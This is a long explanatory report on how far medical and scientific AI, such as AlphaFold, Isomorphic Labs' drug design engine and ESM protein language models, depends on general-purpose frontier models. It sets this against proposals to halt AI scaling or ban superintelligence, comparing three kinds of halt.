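# How much medical and scientific AI depends on general-purpose frontier models

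## The claim that medicine and science can do without further general scaling

Researchers in medicine and the natural sciences use two broad kinds of AI. Some systems are trained for a single task or on a single kind of data. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and other programs search breast X-rays for tumours. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text, code and images and can attempt tasks in almost any field. For most of their short history, they have improved through scaling, in which developers train bigger models on more data with more computation.

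Some campaigners want governments to stop further scaling of general-purpose AI, or to stop it short of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform all humans at most or all mental work. They fear mass unemployment, loss of human control and, in the worst case, extinction. When asked about AI's medical and scientific benefits, they usually answer that society could keep nearly all of them, because they come from specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Whether that is true depends on how people build medical and scientific AI, and on exactly what governments would stop.

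### The campaigners' case and the reply

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement, which now has more than 71,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Its preamble acknowledges that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

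Chase Hardin, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release for the launch (re-posted in March 2026), wrote that leading figures wanted "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond" and were not asking to slow AI down. Several signatories also promised medical benefits. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted tools "that help cure diseases", and quickly. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and expected controllable tools to deliver the benefits more reliably. Nobody quoted in the release explained what those tools would run on.

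Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had made the longer argument some months earlier in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He writes that people have barely begun to exploit the AI they already have, and that some of the most capable systems are narrow and take little computation to train. He estimates that training AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship. He also doesn't think the world is short of scientists. To do better nuclear physics, he writes, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", since physicists already exist; to speed up medicine, "give the biologists, medical researchers, and chemists powerful tools". He admits that cures would take longer this way and calls that "a real cost". He accepts it because new treatments would be worth little in a society that AI had destabilised, and because the benefits would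 still be available after a delay but not after a catastrophe.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that AI in biology should be thought of as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do". He expects the large gains to come from speeding up the whole research process, including designing and running experiments, and not from better data analysis alone. If he is right, a toolbox for human biologists would miss the main gains.

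Aguirre would allow more kinds of AI than the campaign's slogans suggest, however. He defines "Tool AI" as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at roughly the level of an average human, and guaranteed human control, and his examples include advanced coding assistants. He also concedes that a narrow task can demand broad knowledge. Driving a car is nominally one task, and small systems manage it fairly well, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive understanding of the world. Much clinical work may be like driving in this respect. The most careful version of the campaigners' claim is therefore that general models of about today's ability would stay in use, but nobody needs much stronger ones.

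Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects even that. In September 2026 he responded to Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that would combine a prohibition with a pause on advanced AI development. "More capable AI systems could accelerate medical breakthroughs," he wrote in the ITIF statement, and he argued that a sweeping ban would sacrifice much of that promise because of predictions about what AI might become. He did not name a breakthrough or specify whether the more capable systems would be general or specialised. His reply is a forecast without a supporting example, and roughly the same is true of the signatories' remarks on the other side.

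Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) that intelligence is not what holds medicine back. She blames poor data, the complexity of biology, slow trials and bad incentives. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs approved each year stayed flat. Five-year survival for cancer of the oesophagus was about 20% when her father fell ill in 2011 and 21.9% fourteen years later. She cites AlphaFold as a success that came from attacking one well-defined problem. The Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, described the stakes when introducing a podcast interview with her in April 2026. If superintelligence would cure cancer, it said, then anyone who slows it down is in effect letting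 people die. Javorsky denies the premise.

Her figures show that more knowledge has not brought more cures. They are weaker evidence that more intelligence wouldn't help, because a literature too large for anyone to keep up with is also a good argument for machines that can read it. If she is right about the obstacles, they hold back specialised tools too. She argues that cancer patients would lose little from a halt on general AI, not that specialised tools such as AlphaFold can do what general models do. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* questions the AlphaFold example itself, because structural biologists had already assembled the data that AlphaFold learned from and no equivalent dataset exists for cancer. Problems involving single molecules are the easiest for such models, but they are also the furthest from the diseases that patients have.

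People disagree partly because they use the same words for different kinds of AI. Demsas, in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (2026), distinguishes what three company leaders mean when they talk about AI and cancer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools like AlphaFold that speed up protein prediction and drug discovery. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a man who used ChatGPT to find the people, equipment and techniques for a personalised vaccine for his dog; the chatbot made no drug, but it helped an outsider through the process. Amodei, as Demsas reads him, is counting on models that train better models until one can solve nearly anything. A ban on superintelligence would end Amodei's plan but leave Hassabis's tools unaffected. People could still get the kind of help Brockman described if today's chatbots remained available.

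### General, specialised, foundation and frontier

A **specialised system** learns one task or one kind of scientific data; campaigners usually call this "narrow AI". A **general-purpose model** learns from broad data, mostly text, code and images, and can attempt tasks in many fields. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but by late 2026 the term applies to models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the research institute Epoch AI tried out on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

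A **foundation model** is a pretrained model that people can adapt to many later tasks, and it is not necessarily a frontier model. Evo 2, for example, is a foundation model trained on DNA sequences. Geneticists can use it to study many questions about genomes, but it cannot write a discharge letter or debug a program, and it is far from the frontier of general AI. Claude Fable 5.2 is both a foundation model and a frontier model. The fact that a drug company has built its own foundation model is therefore not evidence either way about whether it needs frontier models.

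Experts draw the line between general and specialised AI in different places. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, includes AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 in a table of *general-purpose* systems, on the grounds that scientists can adapt a structure predictor to related tasks such as finding where a drug molecule binds. Its glossary also has a separate entry for specialised models that learn from biological or chemical data, which seems to fit Evo 2 as well. If a ban on large general-purpose models followed the table's usage, it might cover the systems that campaigners promise to spare. From here on, this report counts AlphaFold and Evo 2 as specialised, which fits the campaigners' claim better.

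**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Aguirre cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers often keep the figure secret, so there may well be larger runs. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

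**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on data from a particular field or task, such as training a general model on clinical notes. It requires access to the model's parameters, or a developer who offers the training as a service. Anyone can download the parameters of an **open-weight model**, run it on their own machines and adapt it.

### How a system can depend on general AI

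The most direct way for medical or scientific AI to depend on a frontier model is to run on one. A clinical assistant that passes each doctor's question to a model at OpenAI or Anthropic gets better when the company releases a better model and stops working if the company switches the model off. But a product can run on a frontier model without needing one, because the developer may have picked the strongest model for convenience when a much weaker one would have done the job. To find out, someone has to remove or replace the model and measure what changes, which AI researchers call an ablation.

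Many developers instead fine-tune a smaller general model, often an open-weight one. Their product does not need a frontier company when it is used, though it may have needed one earlier. Aguirre notes that companies already "distil" small models from large ones, training the small model to imitate the large model's outputs. A hospital's modest in-house model may therefore have been distilled from a frontier model, and if frontier models stop improving, small models lose one of the ways in which they get better.

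General models can also help when software is being written. Suppose a biologist writes a program for analysing gene activity with help from a general coding model. The finished program runs without the model, but the next version would take her longer to write without it. This dependence is easy to miss because inspecting the program will not reveal it.

Specialised systems also use the same chips as general ones and borrow their designs. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most leading general models, proved effective in translation before it spread to images, speech and biological sequences. How much the chip supply depends on the frontier companies can only be estimated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers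 together probably used less than half. Chipmakers would still have a large market without them, although some of it serves other companies' general models.

General AI may, however, draw money away from medicine, as Javorsky argues. She notes that biotechnology's share of funding is at a 20-year low, and that the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion is 1.3% of what she expects private markets to spend on the race to superintelligence in 2026. But she does not show that halting the race would move that money to cancer research, since investors could put it into anything else.

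Some systems need none of this. For example, a university group might write a small image classifier by hand and train it on its own hospital's scans, using gaming graphics cards. That classifier would be hardly affected if every general model disappeared.

Most projects mix specialised and general-purpose models. A laboratory might predict a structure with AlphaFold, ask a frontier model which experiment to try next, and analyse the results with code from a coding assistant. Even if AlphaFold can do without further general scaling, it doesn't follow that the laboratory can.

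### Three kinds of halt

"Stopping general scaling" can mean at least three policies, and a medical system may be viable under one but not another. Each case below therefore has to be checked against all of them.

The mildest is a **halt on larger general models**, in which nobody trains a general-purpose model beyond today's scale, but existing models stay in use and specialised training continues. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that plenty of further work on models no bigger than GPT-4 and its contemporaries would be enough for "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". That was an offhand guess about the economy as a whole. But a halt would not stop abilities from improving right away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the first, largest stage and from letting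 models compute for longer before they answer.

A **cap on all large training runs** forbids any run above a set amount of compute, whatever the model is for. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, training compute doubles in about five months, so frontier models would reach the cap almost immediately, if they have not already. A system trained with as much compute as AlphaFold would be far below it. Aguirre expects that regulators may have to lower the cap as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, and each reduction would bring it closer to the compute used for the larger scientific models.

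Under a **withdrawal of existing general models**, companies must also shut down general-purpose models already in use. Aguirre does not propose this. It is on the list because the Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a regulator could read that as covering models now on sale.

| How the system depends on general AI | Halt on larger general models | Cap on all large training runs | Withdrawal of existing general models |
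| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs on a frontier model | Keeps working; gains only from refinements to models of today's size | Same, or tighter if the cap is below today's scale | Stops, unless a specialised replacement exists |
| Adapts a smaller general model | Keeps working; no stronger teachers to learn from | Same | Stops if the law covers adapted copies |
| Makers wrote it with a general coding model | Keeps working; coding help improves more slowly | Same | Keeps working; repairs and new versions take longer |
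| Shares chips, designs and funding | Keeps working; may gain or lose as investment shifts | Same, and its own training must fit under the cap | Keeps working; larger shock to chip makers and investors |
| Needs none of these | No effect | No effect unless its own training grows very large | No effect |

The last column assumes that a withdrawal would succeed, but a withdrawal of open-weight models could not fully succeed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments handle such models, points out that nobody can recall a model's parameters once its developer has released them. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was only six or seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks, the one field in which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the comparison. A researcher with a downloaded copy could keep using it in private, but a hospital probably could not, because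 it has to answer to regulators and insurers for the software it uses.

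## AlphaFold, a specialised system for protein structure

AlphaFold is the campaigners' standard example, so it should be the strongest case for their claim. Google DeepMind trained it on scientific data to solve one scientific problem, and it cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein can bind to and what it does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. To find the shape, they have traditionally needed X-ray crystallography or electron microscopy, and a single structure can take months or years. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at around $100,000 or more per structure. Researchers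 have published about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, while databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences. Even for human proteins, experimentally determined structures covered only 17% of the amino acids by 2021, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

For about 50 years scientists tried to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence. Some simulated the physical forces between atoms, which takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. Others compared a protein with its relatives in other species, looking for evolutionary clues to its shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, relies mostly on evolutionary clues, but its designers also built a good deal of geometry into the network.

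### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold's input is the protein's amino-acid sequence. Standard search programs look for related sequences in large databases and line them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one protein per row and corresponding amino acids in the same column. The table contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. For example, if the 20th and 85th amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may stop the protein working unless the other becomes smaller, so the two columns tend to change together over millions of years. AlphaFold can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates.

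The network keeps two arrays of numbers, called representations in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). One encodes the alignment. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein and comes to describe how the two are placed relative to each other. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, refines both. It relies heavily on attention, an operation that updates each item with information from the others, using weights the network calculates. In every block, the network also combines each pair of columns in the alignment, row by row, and adds the result to the entry for that pair, which brings evidence that two positions change together into the pair representation. The pair representation in turn influences the attention within the alignment.

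The entries for different pairs have to be compatible. For any three amino acids *i*, *j* and *k*, the distances must satisfy

d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j),

or no physical object could have them. The designers therefore made the network update the entry for *i* and *j* using the entries for *i* and *k* and for *k* and *j*, for every possible *k*. Nothing forces the numbers to obey the inequality, but the arrangement makes it easier for the network to learn consistent geometry.

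Next, the structure module turns the pair representation into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module repeatedly shifts and rotates them. The pieces do not have to stay joined in a chain at this stage, so the network can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. Small additional networks set the angles of the side chains, the parts in which amino acids differ. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs impossible bonds and contacts, although Jumper and colleagues found that this does not make the structure more accurate overall.

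The output then goes back into the network for another pass. This step, which the designers call recycling, improves accuracy considerably and adds little to training time. To see how the predicted structure develops, Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from a single prediction. For some proteins, the network had the right shape after a few layers. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging parts of the structure almost until the end.

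AlphaFold also estimates its accuracy for each amino acid, on a scale from 0 to 100. During training, the network learns to predict how well the local distances in its structure match those in the experimental one. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.76. Biologists can therefore use the scores to decide which parts of a prediction to rely on.

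The main training signal is the distance between predicted and true atom positions. The training program lines up the two structures on one amino acid, measures how far every atom is from its true position, and repeats this for every other amino acid. It also hides random parts of the sequence alignment and trains the network to fill them in. Because solved structures were scarce, the team used an early version of the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained the network again from scratch on a mixture of these and real structures.

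AlphaFold 2 depends on evolutionary evidence, so its accuracy drops sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences. It is also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

Drugs work by binding to proteins, and AlphaFold 2 did not model drug molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts complexes of proteins bound to each other, to DNA or RNA, or to small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two large changes. AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment less and replaces the Evoformer with a simpler module that works mainly on pairs. It also replaces the structure module, which was tailored to amino acids, with a diffusion module. Diffusion is the technique behind many AI image generators. In training, the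 network receives atom coordinates with random noise added and learns to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Since the method works on individual atoms, it can handle almost any molecule.

On 428 complexes of proteins with small molecules, AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed the standard docking programs for fitting a molecule into a protein, even though those programs had information from the solved structure. But because it uses diffusion, the model sometimes produced plausible but false structure in regions that have no fixed shape, much as chatbots produce plausible but false statements. To discourage this, the developers had to add predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data. Some of the model's abilities also peaked early in training and then declined, most likely because there were too few training examples.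 On RNA, it did not match the best entry that human experts had helped to prepare.

### The archive, the contest and the computing

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the structures they solve. In *Starting at Go* (2023), an article about AlphaFold's Lasker Award, the cell biologist James Rothman stresses that the system rested on decades of such experiments. Replacing 130,000 of the structures, which DeepMind got for free, would cost about $13 billion at Hill and Stein's figure of $100,000 each.

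The field also had a fair test in CASP, a community contest that since 1994 has given participants the sequences of proteins whose shapes other groups are working out by experiment. Participants can't look up the answers, and independent assessors score the predictions. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement until 2016, with the difficult proteins remaining out of reach. CASP made these limits visible, and its 2020 results left little doubt that AlphaFold had succeeded.

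AlphaFold needed little computing by the standards of general AI. Jumper and colleagues trained a network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Google rates each two-core chip at up to 123 trillion operations per second, so the run could have used at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, and at 40% of full speed the total would be 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The team trained five final networks and an early one that supplied extra data, so all six may have taken around 2 × 10²² FLOP, not counting failed experiments.

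On these numbers, Aguirre appears to exaggerate when he says AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one AlphaFold training run took about a seven-thousandth of that. His ratio would be about right for Grok 4, and the correction barely weakens his argument.

AlphaFold 2 draws on published ideas from language research. It uses attention, the core of the transformer, and its training exercise of filling in hidden parts of the alignment comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Jumper and colleagues also credit advances in computer vision. But AlphaFold 2 contains no language model trained on human text, and BERT was tiny compared with today's frontier models. If larger general models had never existed, DeepMind could still have built AlphaFold 2 in much the same way.

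### What researchers have done with it

At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since put predictions for over 214 million proteins online, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* (2025). Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis set up in 2021, says more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

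The benefit to science is harder to measure. In the most extensive evaluation, the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), an innovation policy research group, examined 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. It compared work building on AlphaFold 2 with ordinary structural biology and with other prominent advances of the same period. According to a summary by seongokryu in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, the group also matched similar researchers and compared changes over time. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods.

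Google DeepMind (2025) reports from the evaluation that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures and were 9.3% more likely to publish research related to disease. Papers building on AlphaFold 2 and comparable advances gained 25% to 30% more citations, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2. A clinical citation shows that someone writing about patients found the work relevant, but it doesn't show that the work led to a treatment.

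Hill and Stein get a different result for the whole field. The number of experimental structures entering the Protein Data Bank has hardly changed since 2021, and neither has the number of papers reporting them. Both findings could be true, because the total might barely move if only a minority of laboratories became much more productive. But AlphaFold's users may also have done better without it. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu that found highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Matching can reduce this problem but can't remove it, so the 40% figure is probably best read as an upper estimate of what AlphaFold caused.

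Structural biologists use the predictions mostly to help with experiments. X-ray data are easier to interpret when researchers have a similar structure to start from. Among proteins with no relative whose structure had been solved, the use of such starting points rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's release, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a digest of Hill and Stein's paper.

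A natural experiment provides the clearest evidence of a wider benefit. Hill and Stein studied 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for those 8% but gave the others their first structure. Basic research on the second group then rose by 15% to 40% relative to the first. Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research in the first three years, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. That estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private, so the data would miss much of what a company like Isomorphic Labs does.

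### From structures to drugs

Isomorphic Labs is the most direct attempt to use AlphaFold to develop medicines. When the company introduced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, in February 2026, it wrote that understanding molecular structures "was not sufficient" for designing drugs by computer. Chemists also need to know, for instance, how strongly a molecule binds and whether the protein has hidden pockets where a drug could attach, both of which IsoDDE predicts.

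It is also more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar molecules. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that in the hardest tests, which used structures least like the training data, the system placed the small molecule correctly about half the time, against a quarter for AlphaFold 3. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He added that outsiders know none of the details, because the company has kept the methods secret.

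Isomorphic raised $600 million from investors in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November. It has worked with Eli Lilly and Novartis since 2024 and with Johnson & Johnson since January 2026. In late November 2026 it also partnered with MSD, which is combining its own data with Isomorphic's engine to look for cancer drugs, according to *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026).

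No patient has yet benefited, however. Hassabis originally said that AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). By May he was saying that he "misspoke" about the first date and had meant preclinical work (Quartz, 2026). Isomorphic Labs' November 17 funding announcement (2026) mentions positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, "setting the stage for clinical entry", but does not name the first drug or give a date for the first human dose.

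Even a good drug candidate would still have to pass three phases of human testing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which draws on figures from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists the share of drugs that pass each phase as about 70% in phase 1, 33% in phase 2 and 25% to 30% in phase 3, so a drug entering trials has roughly a one-in-sixteen chance of passing all three. The tracker found no AI-discovered drug with full US approval as of October 2026. This fits Javorsky's complaint about slow trials, which a better structure predictor would not shorten.

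### Whether other fields can follow

The Innovation Growth Lab says narrow AI suits problems that hold back a whole field, have a very large number of possible solutions, and have data to train on. The first two conditions are common in medicine, but the third is much rarer. Judging by CASP, a fourth condition is a scoring rule that everyone accepts. Researchers can compare a predicted protein structure atom by atom with an experimental one. How to score a prediction of a drug's effect on a tumour is less obvious, because the result may depend on the patient, the dose and the time of measurement.

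AlphaFold's record suggests that data matter a great deal. It does best on single proteins, for which the archive is large, and AlphaFold 3 struggled where examples were few or unfamiliar. A field with no archive would start from a much worse position.

Other fields can try to build their own archives. In October 2026, the non-profit research organisation Biohub and its partners announced a $1.8 billion effort to collect open data on how cells respond to drugs, genetic changes and other interventions. According to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026), Biohub has committed $500 million, the US Department of Energy will spend more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are adding $300 million between them. The rest appears to be the value of existing datasets, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed with more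 than $500 million of earlier federal money. The new money therefore comes to about $1.3 billion, roughly a tenth of what it would cost to replace the protein structures.

That comparison may be too pessimistic, because laboratory automation can make some cell measurements far cheaper than determining a protein structure. Better methods can also get more out of existing data. It is unclear how much IsoDDE's performance depends on private data, but Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the rival model Boltz-2, doubts that such data were essential. He told *Nature* that developers could still improve their models a good deal without new data.

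If the cell project succeeds, it will considerably strengthen the campaigners' case by extending AlphaFold's approach from single molecules to something closer to disease. For now it is a plan to gather data. Nobody knows how much data a useful model of a cell would need, and this can't be determined from AlphaFold, which used an archive that already existed.

### AlphaFold under the three halts

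A halt on larger general models would not stop people from using AlphaFold or developers from training successors. Those developers might lose some ideas that work on larger general models would have produced, but the ideas that AlphaFold's developers borrowed came from much smaller systems.

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on all training would not affect AlphaFold either, because one AlphaFold 2 run used less than a hundred-thousandth of that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest specialised protein models has recently grown about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from AlphaFold 2's level would reach the cap in about 15 years, or in about six at the top of Epoch's wide range of uncertainty. A much lower limit for biology could matter sooner. A US order, discussed in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, required developers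 to report models trained on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations. AlphaFold 2 was below that threshold, but its successors might not be, and a government worried about biological weapons could turn a reporting threshold into a limit.

AlphaFold would also remain available if existing general models were withdrawn, unless the law classified it as one. The table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that this is a real risk for AlphaFold 3. The label "superintelligence" could cause similar confusion, because NIH (2026) uses "Super Intelligence (SI) models" for the cell models it hopes to support. With sensible definitions, the 214 million predictions would stay online and laboratories could make new ones on their own machines. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on a single graphics processor. Scientists could also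 use other models, including ESMFold2, which is open. *Biological Molecules as Language* reports that it equals AlphaFold 3 on single proteins when both use alignments.

It is less clear whether drug design built on AlphaFold depends on general-purpose models. Isomorphic Labs says it combines its simulation models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems, but has not disclosed whether those agents run on a general model such as Google's Gemini. If they do, a withdrawal of general models would take away part of its process, though not the models that predict how molecules fit together. Under a halt at today's scale, Isomorphic would keep its current agents but miss any improvement that better ones would have made to its choice of drugs.

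## Protein and genome language models

Developers train protein and genome language models with the method behind chatbots, in which a network learns to predict missing text, but use amino acids or DNA letters instead of words. These models start with less information than AlphaFold, whose designers gave it alignments of related proteins and built geometry into the network. They do not need a general-purpose model to run. But they have improved much as general-purpose models have, by training on more data with more computation, so limits on scaling could affect them more than AlphaFold.

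### Learning from sequences alone

The ESM models, the best-known family for proteins, learn by filling in blanks. A program hides some of the amino acids in a protein, and the network assigns a probability to each possible amino acid at every hidden position. If M is the set of hidden positions and xᵢ is the amino acid that belongs at position i, training reduces

loss = − Σ (i in M) log p(xᵢ | visible amino acids),

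averaged over a very large number of proteins. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the right answers. Evo 2, which works on DNA, instead reads a sequence from one end and predicts the next letter, as a chatbot's model predicts the next piece of a word. Neither exercise needs anyone to label the data, so developers can train on billions of sequences whose structure and function nobody has studied.

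*ESM Cambrian*, EvolutionaryScale's introduction to one of the models it developed, explains why predicting hidden amino acids teaches the network some biology. Evolution keeps only mutations that leave a protein working, so the surviving sequences carry traces of what the protein has to do. These traces include the paired changes that AlphaFold finds in an alignment, so a network that predicts a hidden amino acid well has probably learned to use the amino acids that touch it in the folded protein.

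Researchers can check whether a protein language model has learned about protein structure by freezing the network and fitting a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to its internal attention patterns to predict which pairs of amino acids touch. *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides by Yoo on the latest ESM models, notes that the regression was fitted to only 20 proteins before being tested on 20,775 others. Twenty examples are too few to learn how proteins fold, so most of the information must already have been in the language model.

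This doesn't mean that the network has learned the physics of folding. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier model, ESM-2, after noticing that it consistently made the mistake of predicting a fragment of the usual structure when given a variant form of a protein. Their paper, *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, traces the model's predictions to statistics about short stretches of sequence that interact. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises the finding as the model memorising and retrieving patterns of amino acids that evolve together. If that is right, the model stores in its parameters roughly what AlphaFold looks up in an alignment. It would then be weakest on proteins unlike any in its training data, and would improve with more training sequences and more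 parameters.

### ESM3, ESMC and ESMFold2

ESM3 extends the method beyond sequences. *Unlocking Multimodal Protein Language Models at Inference Time* (2026) describes it as a generative model of a protein's sequence, structure and function together. For instance, a researcher can give it the shape of a protein's backbone and ask for a sequence that would fold into that shape.

ESMC is a parallel family of models that represents proteins for use in other programs. Its makers trained it on about 2.8 billion sequences, 56 times as many as ESM-2 had, including many from microbes in soil, seawater and animal guts. They now work at Biohub, the non-profit behind the cell-data project. In May 2026 it released ESMFold2, which uses ESMC's representations to predict proteins' three-dimensional structures (Biohub, 2026).

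ESMFold2 keeps the largest ESMC model fixed and combines the output of all 80 of its layers into a table of amino-acid pairs, much like AlphaFold's pair representation. It repeatedly passes this table through the same folding layers to refine it, and a diffusion module then produces atom coordinates, as in AlphaFold 3. Adding an alignment is optional. The table below gives results on FoldBench, a standard set of tests, from Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* and *Biological Molecules as Language*. For single proteins, the score measures how well distances between atoms match the real structure, up to a maximum of 1. For complexes, it is the share of predictions in which the molecules meet in roughly the right way.

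| Test | ESMFold2 without alignment | ESMFold2 with alignment | AlphaFold 3 with alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single proteins | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| Proteins bound to DNA | 80% | 79% | 82% |

The antibody result matters most for medicine, because antibodies account for about a quarter of new drug approvals in the United States. One would also expect alignments to help least with antibodies, which mutate quickly to match new threats and so have no long shared history with their targets for an alignment to reveal. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so 50% against 47% is a narrow lead. ESMFold2 gains much more when it makes 1,000 predictions for each complex and selects the one with the highest confidence score, which raises its success rate from 49% to 65%.

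Outside scientists were impressed but had reservations. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, Sergey Ovchinnikov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that Isomorphic Labs had already made large gains on interacting proteins, and that Biohub had not compared ESMFold2 directly with some strong open models. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, because his team had found that the first ESMFold did poorly on them.

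ESMFold2 is also less independent of alignments than the middle column suggests. Its training data include both experimental structures and structures that AlphaFold predicted, according to Biohub's model card, *ESMFold2*. Latent Space's *ESM*, the page for a podcast interview with Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, says this makes the system partly a distillation of AlphaFold. ESMFold2 therefore learned from another AI system, but a specialised one.

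Biohub then ran the system in reverse to design proteins that stick to a chosen target. For a candidate sequence x, its structure s and a target t, the program searches for a high value of

p(x, s) = p(s | x, t) · p(x).

ESMC supplies p(x), which is high for sequences that look like real proteins, and ESMFold2 supplies p(s | x, t), which is higher for sequences whose placement against the target it predicts with confidence. The program starts with a blend of amino acids at each position and adjusts the blend step by step until it reaches a single sequence.

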